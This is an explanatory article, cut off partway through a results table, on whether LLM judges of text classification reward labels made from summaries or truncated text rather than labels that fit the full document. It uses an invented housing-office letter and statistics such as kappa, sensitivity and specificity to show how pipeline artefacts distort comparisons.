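# Do LLM judges of text classification reward how a label was made instead of whether it fits?

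## How texts get their labels and how an LLM judge scores them

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories, for example sorting support tickets by type of problem or news stories by topic. A written codebook defines the categories and gives rules for borderline cases. For decades, people applied codebooks by hand or trained small statistical models on texts that people had already labelled. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can now do the same work from a written instruction.

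Checking labels by hand is slow and expensive, so many teams give that job to a language model as well. An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or accepts another system's output, here the category assigned to a text. Its verdict is its decision that a label fits (accept) or does not (reject). People who check labels also give verdicts.

A judge's verdict should depend only on semantic alignment, which is how well the full text fits the codebook's definition of the category. Each label is produced by a labelling pipeline, which is all the steps from raw text to assigned category. Pipelines differ a lot. For example, one may classify whole documents while another classifies summaries of them. If a judge is too lenient towards one pipeline's labels, a comparison of the two pipelines partly measures that leniency.

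### One letter through a pipeline

Suppose a city housing office sorts tenants' letters into thirty categories and receives one that is 2,400 words long. The first 1,800 words describe mould in a child's bedroom, a boiler that failed in November and eleven emails that the landlord never answered. The tenant then mentions a notice to leave the flat by 31 March, which arrived a week after a city inspector's visit. The last paragraph asks the office to stop the eviction. The tenant describes the repair problems at length as evidence that the landlord is retaliating.

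In the codebook, "Repairs and habitability" covers requests for the office to make a landlord fix a defect. "Eviction and termination" covers requests for the office to stop, delay or review the end of a tenancy. Under a borderline rule, a letter reporting both a defect and a notice also belongs in this category if the tenant wants help with the notice. "General landlord–tenant dispute" is for letters that fit none of the specific categories. The correct label for the letter is therefore "Eviction and termination".

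Before any model reads the letter, someone has to decide what counts as the text. It could be the letter alone, the letter with its attachments, or the tenant's whole correspondence. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of how people use Microsoft's workplace chatbot, classifies one randomly chosen user prompt per conversation and supplies three other prompts from the same conversation as context, because a prompt like "give me 10 more" can't be classified on its own.

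Next the pipeline may shorten the text. With a limit of 500 words, the labelling model gets mould and the boiler and nothing else. With a summary of twenty words, it might get this: "A tenant describes persistent mould, a broken boiler and a landlord who ignored repeated repair requests, and asks for help." Every word of that is true. The notice has gone, though, and with it the only fact that decides the category. (How often summaries do this to real texts is a matter for experiment.)

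Thirty definitions make a long prompt, so many pipelines shortlist categories first. A common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. It keeps the few categories whose definitions are closest to the text. For the summary above, the shortlist might contain Repairs and habitability, Heating and energy, Health hazards, and General landlord–tenant dispute. The labelling model then cannot choose Eviction, however capable it is, because that category is not on the shortlist.

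The model then picks one category. It picks Repairs, a summary-mediated label, if it works from the summary, and that is the best answer available from those twenty words. It picks Eviction, a direct label, if it works from the original letter and applies the borderline rule.

In the last step, an LLM judge receives a prompt that normally contains some version of the text, the category with its definition, and an instruction about how to answer. For example, in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026) derived labels for people, places and organisations in Luxembourgish sentences from Wikipedia links, then had a judge filter the sentences. In the prompt, they list the permitted labels, ask whether the given ones are correct and complete, tell the model to be decisive, and require an answer of 1 (keep) or 0 (discard).

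If that prompt contains only the summary of the tenant's letter and the label Repairs, the judge has no basis for rejecting the label. Given all 2,400 words and the borderline rule, the judge has enough information to reject it, but may still accept it because three quarters of the letter is about repairs.

### Two pipelines in use

Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024) built *TnT-LLM* at Microsoft to find out what people were using the Bing chatbot for. It is old by the field's standards, but later work keeps borrowing from it. The system first writes a codebook. A language model summarizes each conversation in a sample of several thousand in about twenty words. A model then reads the summaries in batches of 200, drafts a list of categories from the first batch, revises the list against each new batch, and finally reviews it. The best version used GPT-4 and produced 10 categories of user intent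 and 25 subject domains, which people then edited lightly for clarity. GPT-4 next labels each conversation with a primary category and any others that apply, and the labels are then used to train small, cheap classifiers for use at scale.

In TnT-LLM, the summaries shape the codebook, but GPT-4 labels the conversations themselves, so these count as direct labels. The summaries can still do harm, because a distinction they omit is unlikely to become a category. If the housing office built its codebook this way and most blurbs left out the notices, there might be no Eviction category. At least one later team gave up on the summary step. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) reports that when its researchers clustered conversation summaries, five of the eight clusters were indistinguishable variants of greeting, reflecting and asking. TnT-LLM is still in use, however.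 *AI in the Enterprise* took some of its intent categories from a TnT-LLM run on public ChatGPT conversations, and *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) uses TnT-LLM's codebook phase as a state-of-the-art baseline for software engineering data.

Wan and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge. For each conversation, three human raters and GPT-4 saw the assigned category next to a random other category from the same list and picked the more accurate one. The human raters didn't know which method had produced which label, and the order of the options was random. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority more closely than the humans agreed with one another. That's encouraging, but a random alternative makes for an easy test. Put Repairs next to Parking permits, and anyone who reads the tenant's letter will choose Repairs. The test then scores a hit for a wrong label. (Raters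 could also answer "None", with instructions to do so as rarely as possible.)

The other pipeline is in commercial use, and its judge scores every label. Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs*, map the risks that large US companies disclose in their annual reports to a list of 140 risk categories. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reads the report's whole risk section, which runs from 4,000 to 20,000 words, and extracts risks, each with a free-form tag and a supporting quote, without seeing the 140 categories. A small embedding model then matches each quote to the category with the nearest description. Every quote gets a category this way, even if none on the list is suitable, so the system needs a filter. A separate LLM instance scores how well the quote matches the category description, from 1 (clearly wrong)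 to 5 (perfect match), and adds a sentence of reasoning. The system keeps labels that score 4 or 5.

Across the S&P 500 companies, the judge scored 16,615 matches. It gave a 5 to about half of them (8,344), a 4 to 2,344, a 3 to only 599, a 2 to 4,037 and a 1 to 1,291. So 10,688 matches, or 64.3%, scored 4 or 5 and were kept. The judge scores a quote, which can match a category perfectly while the surrounding pages qualify or redirect it, much as a sentence about mould would match Repairs in the tenant's letter. The 64.3% is therefore not the accuracy of the embedding step. Dolphin and colleagues validate the output without human verdicts on the matches, by showing that companies in the same industry have more similar risk profiles than companies in different industries (average similarity 0.254 against 0.156). That is decent evidence that the categories carry real information, but it does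 little to test the judge, because a mistake that recurs across all pharmaceutical companies would also make those companies look more alike.

In their own error analysis, Dolphin and colleagues found that the judge had wrongly rejected some matches. One category described risks from drug and device approval, "including FDA approvals" (the FDA is the American regulator), and 179 matches to it scored below 4. In about 30% of these, the quote concerned European or British regulators, and the judge marked it down for not being about the FDA. Dolphin and colleagues regard these as legitimate approval risks and blame the wording of the description, which they had an AI agent rewrite.

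### Accuracy, acceptance rate and kappa

Suppose the housing office takes 100 labels from one pipeline and collects a judge's verdict and a careful human verdict on each. The numbers are invented:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Human rejects | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If the human verdicts are right, the pipeline's accuracy, the share of its labels that fit, is 80%. The judge's acceptance rate is 90%, so reporting it as accuracy overstates the pipeline's accuracy by ten percentage points. The judge and the human agree on 82 labels: 76 that both accept and 6 that both reject. The judge's sensitivity, the share of fitting labels it accepts, is 76/80, or 95%. Its specificity, the share of unfitting labels it rejects, is 6/20, or 30%.

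Agreement of 82% sounds respectable until one notices that a judge that accepted everything would reach 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their overall acceptance rate but gave verdicts independently of the other. In the example, both would accept in 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 of cases and both would reject in 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so pₑ = 0.74 and κ = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31. The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of zero.

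The same raw agreement can give a much higher kappa. Two native speakers checked 500 of the Luxembourgish sentences for Plum and colleagues and agreed on 414, or 83%, with a kappa of 0.66. GPT-5 matched their consensus on 405, or 81%, with a kappa of 0.62. These figures imply that chance agreement was only about one half, lower than in the housing example because keep and discard verdicts were more evenly balanced.

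A judge's kappa means little without the kappa between humans for comparison. In *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), GPT-4o rated whether subcategories sat at the right level of detail under their parent categories. Its kappas with two annotators were 0.459 and 0.461, while the annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.351. Raw agreement was 74% with the first annotator and 72% with the second, so kappa and raw agreement can rank raters in opposite orders. In the TnT-LLM pairwise test, GPT-4's kappa with the human majority was 0.558 for intent and 0.578 for domain, while pairs of humans averaged 0.477 and 0.484. When TnT-LLM let raters assign as many categories as they thought applied, GPT-4's kappa fell to 0.271 for intent and 0.102 for domain, below the 0.427 and 0.467 among humans, because GPT-4 applied categories much more liberally.

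Kappa does not distinguish wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. A single kappa for a pooled set of labels can therefore hide that a judge is lenient towards one pipeline and strict towards another. Detecting this requires a different measure.

### What counts as a pipeline artefact

For any label, let J be 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if the judge rejects it. (A 1-to-5 score needs a cut-off first, such as the 4 that Dolphin and colleagues use.) Let F be 1 if the label fits the full text under the codebook and 0 if it doesn't. Then J − F is 0 when the judge is right, +1 when it accepts a label that doesn't fit, and −1 when it rejects one that does. The mean of J − F over a pipeline's labels is the acceptance rate minus the accuracy, which measures how far the judge overrates that pipeline.

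A pipeline artefact is a property of how a label was produced that is systematically related to the judge's errors about fit. It is present when the mean of J − F differs between pipelines:

E[J − F | pipeline A] ≠ E[J − F | pipeline B]

Subtracting F is essential because acceptance rates can differ between pipelines even when the judge is accurate. Suppose the judge accepts 84% of direct labels and 70% of summary-mediated ones. If 84% of the direct labels fit and 70% of the summary-mediated ones do, an accurate judge would produce the same difference. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about judges that score their own outputs above those of other models, since those outputs may be better. The paper simulates a judge with a fixed bias of 0.25 points towards its own outputs and varies only their true quality. When those outputs are worse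 than the other models', the bias offsets the difference in quality and the judge's average scores look fair. When they are better, the gap in scores exaggerates the bias. Acceptance rates alone, whether equal or unequal, therefore can't show whether a judge is biased. That requires an independent measure of fit, which in practice is a set of human verdicts, and the use of those verdicts must also be justified.

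The published test closest to this definition is in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). They calibrate a judge's scores against a small set of trusted labels, then check, for each system under evaluation, whether the average difference between trusted label and calibrated score is zero. In their chatbot benchmark, the calibration held for three of the systems they tested it on and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, where the average difference was −0.31. The trusted labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the result shows only that the test can detect a shift between two models' ratings.

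One consequence of the definition may look odd. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the expected acceptance rate in terms of the true accuracy θ, the sensitivity q₁ and the specificity q₀:

E[J] = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Subtracting θ gives the mean of J − F, which is (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) − θ(1 − q₁), or wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections. This mean depends on θ, so an imperfect judge with identical error rates for both pipelines will still produce different means if one pipeline is more accurate. With the error rates that Lee and colleagues use for illustration, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a pipeline with 84% accuracy gets an acceptance rate of 80.4%, and one with 70% accuracy gets 72%. The acceptance rates differ by 8.4 points, while the true difference in accuracy is 14 points.

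Under the definition, that is an artefact even though the judge has treated every label alike. The definition is right to count it, because someone comparing the two pipelines would get the size of the difference wrong, but it isn't favouritism. However, the definition misses cases where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections rise together in one pipeline, because they cancel in the mean. Only separate figures for sensitivity and specificity will reveal the change.

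### Visible traces and error mix

An artefact can arise by two routes, and they call for different remedies.

Along the first, which we can call visible traces, the judge's prompt contains something that reveals how the label was made. It may be a summary in place of the full text, a rationale written by the labelling model, or a tag such as "expert-coded". The verdict on the same letter and label can then change with the trace. We can test for this by changing only the trace and checking whether the verdict changes. In the notation above, q₀ and q₁ themselves now depend on the pipeline. This affects attempts to correct for judge error as well as to diagnose it. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, correct for lenient judges by assuming that each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system it evaluates. They call this a strong assumption, and visible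 traces are an obvious way to violate it.

The other route is the mix of errors each pipeline makes. The judge sees only the full text and the label, with no clue to the pipeline, but one pipeline produces more of the wrong labels that this judge tends to accept. Suppose two pipelines are each right on 70 letters out of 100, and the judge accepts all 70. The first pipeline's mistakes are far off, such as Parking permits for a letter about mould, and the judge accepts 3 of the 30. The second pipeline's mistakes are vague, such as General landlord–tenant dispute where a specific category applies, and the judge accepts 24 of the 30 because the letters are disputes between landlords and tenants. The acceptance rates are 73% and 94%, so the mean of J − F is 0.03 for the first pipeline and 0.24 for the second.

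Those numbers are invented, but real LLM judges do accept many wrong answers. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Judging code feedback is quite different from judging categories, so the exact rates may not carry over. If they did, the 14-point difference between the 84% and 70% pipelines would shrink to about 3 points, not counting any effect of the pipelines making different kinds of mistakes.

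A judge may be especially likely to accept a wrong label that names a broad category, because broad categories are seldom flatly false. A judge prompt in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026), which grades a model's predicted label against a known one, has a grade called "Generic", separate from an exact match and defined as "Correct but a coarse hypernym" (a much broader term). A judge that can only accept or reject can't record that distinction, and the word "correct" favours accepting. In the housing codebook, the broad category is wrong for the tenant's letter only because a rule restricts it to letters that fit nothing else, and a judge that is given the category's name without the rule doesn't have the information to reject it.

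The kinds of errors a judge makes can also unfairly lower a pipeline's score. In the Luxembourgish data, GPT-5 kept none of the human-approved sentences that contained a "miscellaneous" entity, although its overall kappa was close to the human level. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, discarded 52 of the 71 sentences with person names that it should have kept. A pipeline that produced many labels of those types would score worse than it should, even if the judge knew nothing about where the labels came from.

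Removing tags and rationales and always giving the judge the original text takes little effort and is worth doing, because it hides traces of how a label was made. But it doesn't change the mix of errors in the labels. The judge may still accept the wrong label Repairs, which came from a summary, even when the summary is not in the prompt, because 1,800 words of the letter support it. An experiment that swapped source tags on identical labels would not reveal the error made by the judge that scored the vague pipeline at 94%. To catch that error, someone has to read the letters and compare human verdicts with the judge's for each pipeline.

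## Labels assigned from a summary instead of the full text

The labelling model chose Repairs for the tenant's letter because the twenty-word summary of the letter left out the notice to leave. Omission is the most obvious way a summary can change a label. A summary also makes the main theme look more typical than it was and rewords the text in language closer to the category names.

### What a summary does to the letter

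A summariser limited to twenty words has to choose what to include. If it hasn't seen the codebook, the space each theme takes up is a natural guide, and three quarters of the letter is about repairs. But the codebook sorts letters by what the tenant wants the office to do, which the tenant states in the last paragraph.

*Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives a small example of a summary leaving out a topic. The method groups similar texts and has a model summarise each group. One group held two questions about booking train tickets and one about cancelling a ticket for a refund, and the summary mentioned only booking. That summary covered several texts, but a summary of a single long letter can leave out a minor theme in the same way.

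*Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) reports something similar for industry codes. The researchers read 25 cases in which relying on GPT-4o mini for a summary led to the wrong code and using Google search snippets led to the right one. In four of them, the model produced no summary. The summaries were fluent but often described the business broadly and left out the most relevant facts about its operations. GPT-4o mini seems to have written them from memory, so they are better evidence of what the model tends to mention than of what it leaves out when it shortens a document.

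Summarizing also makes a text look more typical. The full letter is an odd repair complaint, with an inspector's visit, a notice one week later and a tenant who suspects retaliation. Someone reading it would probably hesitate and look up the borderline rule. The summary describes an ordinary repair complaint that nobody would hesitate to label, so a difficult case becomes an easy one with a different answer. Measurements of this effect seem scarcer than examples of omission.

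Summarizing also changes the wording. Suppose the tenant wrote about "black stuff creeping up the wall by her bed". A summary turns this into "persistent mould", and a more abstract one into "habitability problems", which is almost the name of the category, Repairs and habitability. An embedding shortlist will then rank that category higher, and a judge that reads the summary will find words from the label in it, which may sway its verdict.

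Such rewording can help find themes in novels, where a passage about poverty may never use the word. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Lucy, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) had four small language models retell passages of up to 250 words, then used a standard word-counting method to find topics in the retellings. Crowdworkers compared the leading topic for each set of passages with the theme that readers or study guides had given that set. They rated 59% of topics from summaries and 60% of topics from descriptions "very related", compared with 50% for paraphrases, which stay closer to the original wording. For topics from the original passages, the figure was between 3% and 27%, depending on how many topics the method had to find.

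Lucy and colleagues also looked at the worst errors in a case study of passages about race. Some retellings left out the relevant content, including one that omitted a racist stereotype. Others added details, such as a character's Iranian background, which was true of the book but wasn't in the passage. A judge that reads only the retelling can't tell whether the passage included such a detail or whether the retelling left something out.

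### Who reads the text and who reads the summary

The labeller and the judge can each read the full text or a summary, which gives four combinations. The table assumes that they read the same summary when both read one, and that the labeller assigns the best label it can from what it reads.

| Labeller reads | Judge reads | Label for the tenant's letter | What the judge can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
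| Text | Text | Eviction (right) | Any error that the text and codebook reveal |
| Summary | Text | Repairs (wrong) | Errors caused by the summary, if it reads closely enough |
| Text | Summary | Eviction (right) | Only errors that still show in the summary; it may reject right labels |
| Summary | Summary | Repairs (wrong) | Misreadings of the summary, but no errors caused by it |

The last row is the dangerous one because neither model's input includes the notice, and Repairs fits the text they were given. Running the judge five times or switching to a stronger one won't help. A human checker who reads only the summary will accept Repairs too.

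The case in the third row gets less attention, but it distorts a comparison just as much. The labeller correctly chose Eviction, but the label looks made up to a judge that sees only the summary.

An invented example shows how these two rows combine. Suppose the summaries of 15 out of 100 letters omit the deciding fact and so point to a wrong category, and that the labeller and judge make no other mistakes. All 100 direct labels are then right, but only 85 of the summary-mediated labels are. A judge that sees the full letters accepts exactly the correct labels. A judge that sees only the summaries accepts 85 direct labels and all 100 summary-mediated ones, so it scores the less accurate method higher. Real judges accept many wrong labels, so they would also accept some of the 15 direct labels that look wrong from the summaries, which would narrow the gap.

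Giving the judge a separately written summary helps if that summary keeps the notice, but two summarisers with the same instructions will often leave out the same things. Giving the judge the full text is safer, but it can still fail.

### Verdicts on summaries and on full documents

The most thorough test of how summaries affect LLM judges comes from research on search engines. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models grade documents differently when they read summaries instead of the full text. The models rate how relevant each document is to a query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). This resembles judging a label, with the query in place of the category.

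The documents came from three collections in TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations: the Deep Learning tracks of 2019 and 2020, and a 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using documents it has looked up. Professional assessors had already graded the full documents, and their grades served as the reference. GPT-4o wrote summaries of at most about 80 or 120 tokens (roughly 60 or 90 words). It was prompted to give the main ideas and key facts, with no mention of the query. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, then graded the full documents and both sets of summaries using the same grading prompt.

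The table below includes weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives less weight to small disagreements, such as 2 against 3, than to large ones, such as 0 against 3.

| Judge and input | Weighted kappa with humans: 2019 / 2020 / 2024 | Share graded irrelevant: 2019 / 2020 / 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full document | 0.582 / 0.560 / 0.493 | 46.6% / 56.7% / 21.1% |
| GPT-4o, 80 tokens | 0.583 / 0.561 / 0.493 | 50.0% / 60.6% / 26.1% |
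| GPT-4o, 120 tokens | 0.574 / 0.562 / 0.497 | 49.7% / 59.8% / 26.2% |
| Llama, full document | 0.335 / 0.277 / 0.198 | 46.5% / 54.0% / 21.0% |
| Llama, 80 tokens | 0.362 / 0.245 / 0.165 | 55.4% / 30.0% / 13.3% |
| Llama, 120 tokens | 0.350 / 0.313 / 0.247 | 55.2% / 62.7% / 35.9% |
| Human assessors | | 55.0% / 68.3% / 37.3% |

GPT-4o's kappa hardly changes, even though the share of documents it grades as irrelevant rises by 3 to 5 points in every collection, which brings it closer to the human share. Kappa depends on whether the judge and the human match on each document, so it changes little when new mistakes roughly cancel new corrections.

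In the 2019 figures, if grades 1 to 3 all count as "relevant", GPT-4o's ordinary kappa is 0.517 with full documents and 0.524 with 80-token summaries. Together with the shares in the table, these values imply that raw agreement rose from about 75.7% to 76.2%. As a rough estimate, if every changed verdict went from relevant to irrelevant, about 20 in 1,000 documents went from wrongly accepted to correctly rejected, and about 14 went from correctly accepted to wrongly rejected. Sensitivity would then have fallen from about 82% to 79%, and specificity would have risen from about 70% to 74%.

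So the summaries made GPT-4o a slightly stricter judge of about the same quality. A team that looked only at kappa would miss the change in strictness. If it judged one pipeline's labels from full texts and another's from summaries, two equally good pipelines could score about three points apart.

Llama's results are much stranger. On the 2020 collection, it graded 54.0% of documents irrelevant from the full text, 30.0% from the shorter summaries and 62.7% from the longer ones. Mohtadi and colleagues conclude that the smaller model performs worse when the input is compressed. Compression seems an unlikely cause, because the 2020 passages were already short. Judging the whole collection took 4.1 million input tokens with full passages and 3.8 million with summaries of either length. Llama may have reacted to small differences in phrasing, which would be about as concerning.

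Only the 2024 collection has documents long enough to test compression, averaging about 363 tokens. GPT-4o did about as well there with summaries as with full documents. For Llama, the paper reports that kappa on the relevant-or-irrelevant question fell from 0.381 with full documents to 0.101 and 0.181 with summaries, but the 0.381 is probably an error. The paper also reports Krippendorff's alpha, a similar agreement measure, as 0.120 for the full-document condition. Given the label shares in the table, the two measures should nearly match. If the alpha is right, the full-document kappa was about 0.15 and there was no large drop.

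Mohtadi and colleagues also found that GPT-4o ranked search systems much as the human grades did, whether it read summaries or full documents. This is reassuring for search evaluation, where each judgment of a document applies to every system that retrieved it, so a stricter judge affects all the systems. It is less reassuring when the inputs differ between pipelines. The study also doesn't test the case in the last row of the earlier table. Its judges read summaries, but the queries had not been produced from those summaries, so the labeller and judge couldn't both miss something because the summaries left it out.

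Even the 2024 documents are much shorter than a 2,400-word letter. With longer texts, using the full text seems to help. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), a model compared 100 research papers. When it used full papers, its correlation with human reviewers ranged from about 0.40 to 0.70, depending on how many reviews the system reserved for borderline cases. The correlation was 0.04 to 0.10 lower when it used abstracts.

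The effect of using a summary can also vary with the subject of the text. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score the quality of 73,489 life-science articles, once from title and abstract and once from the full text. Average scores for the 15 journals correlated at 0.93 or better between any two combinations of model and input, but the difference between abstract and full-text scores varied by topic. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, the word "patients" appeared in 31.9% of the articles that scored relatively well on their abstracts and 22.2% of those that scored relatively well on their full texts. Articles about soil tended to score relatively better on their full texts. Thelwall had no human scores, so he could conclude only that at least one input must be biased, not which one. A judge that reads summaries may therefore be stricter on some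 categories in a codebook than on others.

### When a summary helps the judge

The case for summaries is stronger when the summariser is given the question the reader must answer. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) tested this on questions about documents of about 15,000 tokens. The answering model, Qwen3.5-Flash, got 72.6% right from the document alone, 93.0% from a 460-token summary that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the question, and 96.7% from both together. When Qwen wrote its own summaries and read them alongside the document, the longest raised accuracy to 85.9% but the shortest lowered it to 69.3%.

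A summariser given the housing codebook should keep any notice to leave, which is probably the best reason not to dismiss labels assigned from summaries. But it may also choose a category first and then select facts that fit it, leaving a judge that reads only the summary with a one-sided account.

A judge can also read a summary alongside the original. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, built such a pipeline to grade 137 submissions to a mathematics challenge, most of them with supporting code. Models summarised the written proof and the code separately and listed problems in each, and another step compared the two. Three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) then graded the proof and code as correct, partial or seriously flawed, with and without these reviews. They always had the submission itself, and were warned that the reviews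 might be wrong.

On code, the judges' agreement with human graders rose from 54.2% to 63.3%, and kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.39. The starting point was poor, since always answering "partial" would have matched it. On written proofs, agreement fell from 66.2% to 63.3%. The judges passed fewer flawed proofs (4.9% of all verdicts, down from 7.1%) but marked down 35.8% of the correct ones, up from 28.4%. Lists of problems apparently made the judges stricter, which helped on code, where they had been far too lenient, but not on proofs.

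The human graders had also read AI-written summaries and paid special attention to the problems flagged in them, so some of the added agreement on code may come from humans and judges working from similar lists of problems. Sorani and colleagues didn't test the parts of the pipeline separately, so the gain might come more from running the code and recording the results than from the summaries.

### Human views of labels made from summaries

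There is less research on what the labeller reads than on what the judge reads, but *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It uses 72 survey articles about language models, in which experts had sorted 3,815 cited papers into categories. The researchers asked models to organise the same papers from their titles and abstracts, either alone or with machine-written summaries.

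Adding summaries to the abstracts lowered the adjusted Rand index for at least nine of the twelve model configurations. This index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of papers belongs together, corrected for chance. Qwen3-Max's score, for instance, fell from 31.2% to 28.4%. The number of categories also rose for the three models with published counts, in one case from 16.9 to 21.1 per survey. Zhang and colleagues think the extra detail led models to split topics too finely. The result differs from that of the tenant's letter, presumably because these summaries didn't replace any text.

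A three-point drop is also small compared with the differences between human annotators. Two people who organised ten of the surveys scored 69.6% and 23.0% against the experts, and 22.9% against each other. And the models invented their own categories, whereas a labeller with a codebook has to choose from a fixed list.

*TaxoBench* also shows that a measure can give a lot of credit for the right category names even when the papers are in the wrong places. One of its automatic scores compares the chain of category names above each paper with the experts' chain. When Zhang and colleagues kept the experts' names in a simplified tree but assigned the papers to them at random, the tree still scored 77%, while the models' own trees scored about 32% to 42%.

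The benchmark also uses GPT-4o to judge whole category trees, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human experts (average kappa 0.89). But every tree from the organising task in that check was built from titles and abstracts, so it is unknown whether the judge does as well on trees built with summaries.

*Tell, Don't Show* reports human ratings of both kinds of label. Two annotators, who didn't know how the topics had been produced, rated topics for 50 passages from 1 (not relevant) to 3 (very relevant). With Llama 3.1 8B, the leading topic averaged 2.64 when the model had labelled the passage directly, and 2.36 or 2.40 when the topics came from summaries. With GPT-4o mini the order reversed, with averages of 2.59 for direct labels and 2.60 or 2.81 for topics from descriptions. The annotators also rated one deliberately irrelevant topic per passage, and with both models they found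 it more relevant when it came from retellings. That might mean retellings yield vaguer topics, which partly fit any passage. But the direct labels were short phrases and the others were lists of five words, so the difference in format may also have affected the ratings.

No LLM judge took part in that test. There seems to be no published experiment in which an LLM judge and human readers of the full text both assess labels made from summaries and labels made from the originals, so there is little direct evidence on whether judges favour labels made from summaries. The reversal in the housing example follows from its assumptions. How often real summaries omit the fact that decides the label will depend on the texts, the codebook and the summariser's instructions.

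## How much text the labeller and the judge read

Cutting a text short takes less work than summarising it and keeps the author's wording, but the fact that decides the label is lost if it comes after the cut.

People use "length effect" to refer to how much source text the labeller read, how much of it the judge reads, or how long the output being judged is. In text classification, only the first two count as context length. The output is a category name such as "Repairs and habitability", so a judge has very little length to reward. Much of the research on judges and length is about outputs of hundreds or thousands of words, so it doesn't necessarily apply to labels.

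### False rejections and false acceptances

Truncation can cause the same two errors as a summary. If the labeller reads the tenant's whole letter and chooses Eviction, a judge that gets only the first 500 words will reject the correct label. If another labeller chose Repairs from those 500 words, the same judge will accept the wrong label. These errors add up when the two pipelines are compared, because one lowers the better pipeline's score and the other raises the worse one's.

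The labeller and the judge can read different text for reasons other than a word limit. The labelling model in *AI in the Enterprise* gets neighbouring prompts along with the one it labels. A judge that saw only the prompt "give me 10 more" would have to guess whether almost any label fits. A judge would also miss context if a tenant attached the notice as a separate file and only the labeller read attachments.

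### A truncation rule in use

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied how about 12,000 people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months, and compared them with users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o-mini labelled each conversation with one of nine user intents and one of thirty subject domains, and marked whether the user's task was complete by the end. If a message was longer than 5,000 characters, the model received only the first and last 2,500, with a note between them that there was more text. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that 2,500 characters is about 400 English words, or one page, and consider that enough to make intent and context clear.

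For most messages that is probably true. People who paste in a long document tend to put their instruction before or after it, and the rule keeps both ends. It would also work for the tenant's letter, which is about 15,000 characters long by the same conversion. The rule would cut the middle 1,600 words, perhaps including the notice itself, but keep the last paragraph, which asks to stop the eviction. A judge that read the first 5,000 characters instead would get the same amount of text, but all of it would be about repairs, so the judge would reject the label. The labeller and the judge therefore need to read the same parts of the text as well as the same amount.

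The rule fails if the request is in the middle. For example, a letter might open with mould, explain the notice and ask for help on its third page, then close with two pages about the boiler. After the cut, it appears to be only about repairs, and a judge that reads the same shortened version can't discover the mistake. The limit applies to each message separately, so a conversation of fifty short messages stays whole but a single long pasted report loses its middle. Any damage would probably be concentrated in tasks such as summarising and editing documents.

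It's hard to say how much damage the rule does in practice. For intent and domain, Hicke and Tomlinson rely on an earlier finding by Wan and colleagues that GPT-4's labels agreed fairly well with people's. Because GPT-4 is a different model, that finding is weak evidence about GPT-4o-mini's labels for abbreviated messages. Hicke and Tomlinson checked the completion labels themselves, but their two human annotators agreed with each other on only 62% of the sample (kappa 0.25), and the model agreed with one on 52% and the other on 39%. Reweighting the sample to the real mix of labels raises the model's figures to an estimated 72% and 81%. Because the annotators disagreed so often, this check would be unlikely to detect a modest effect of truncation.

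### Judges with the whole text in view

Until recently, giving the judge everything was a poor remedy, because models judged badly when the context was long. *LongRM* (2025) tested models that judge responses against a long context. Most did well with contexts under 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 words, slightly longer than the tenant's letter) they all scored below 50%, no better than guessing.

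Newer models do much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) had judges pick the better of two responses for each of 243 long-context items from the same benchmark. The table gives percent accuracy on the 216 items that fit within the limit of the smallest model, Kev-4B. Kev-4B is a "decision model", which returns probabilities for fixed options without writing any text.

| Judge | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
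|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |
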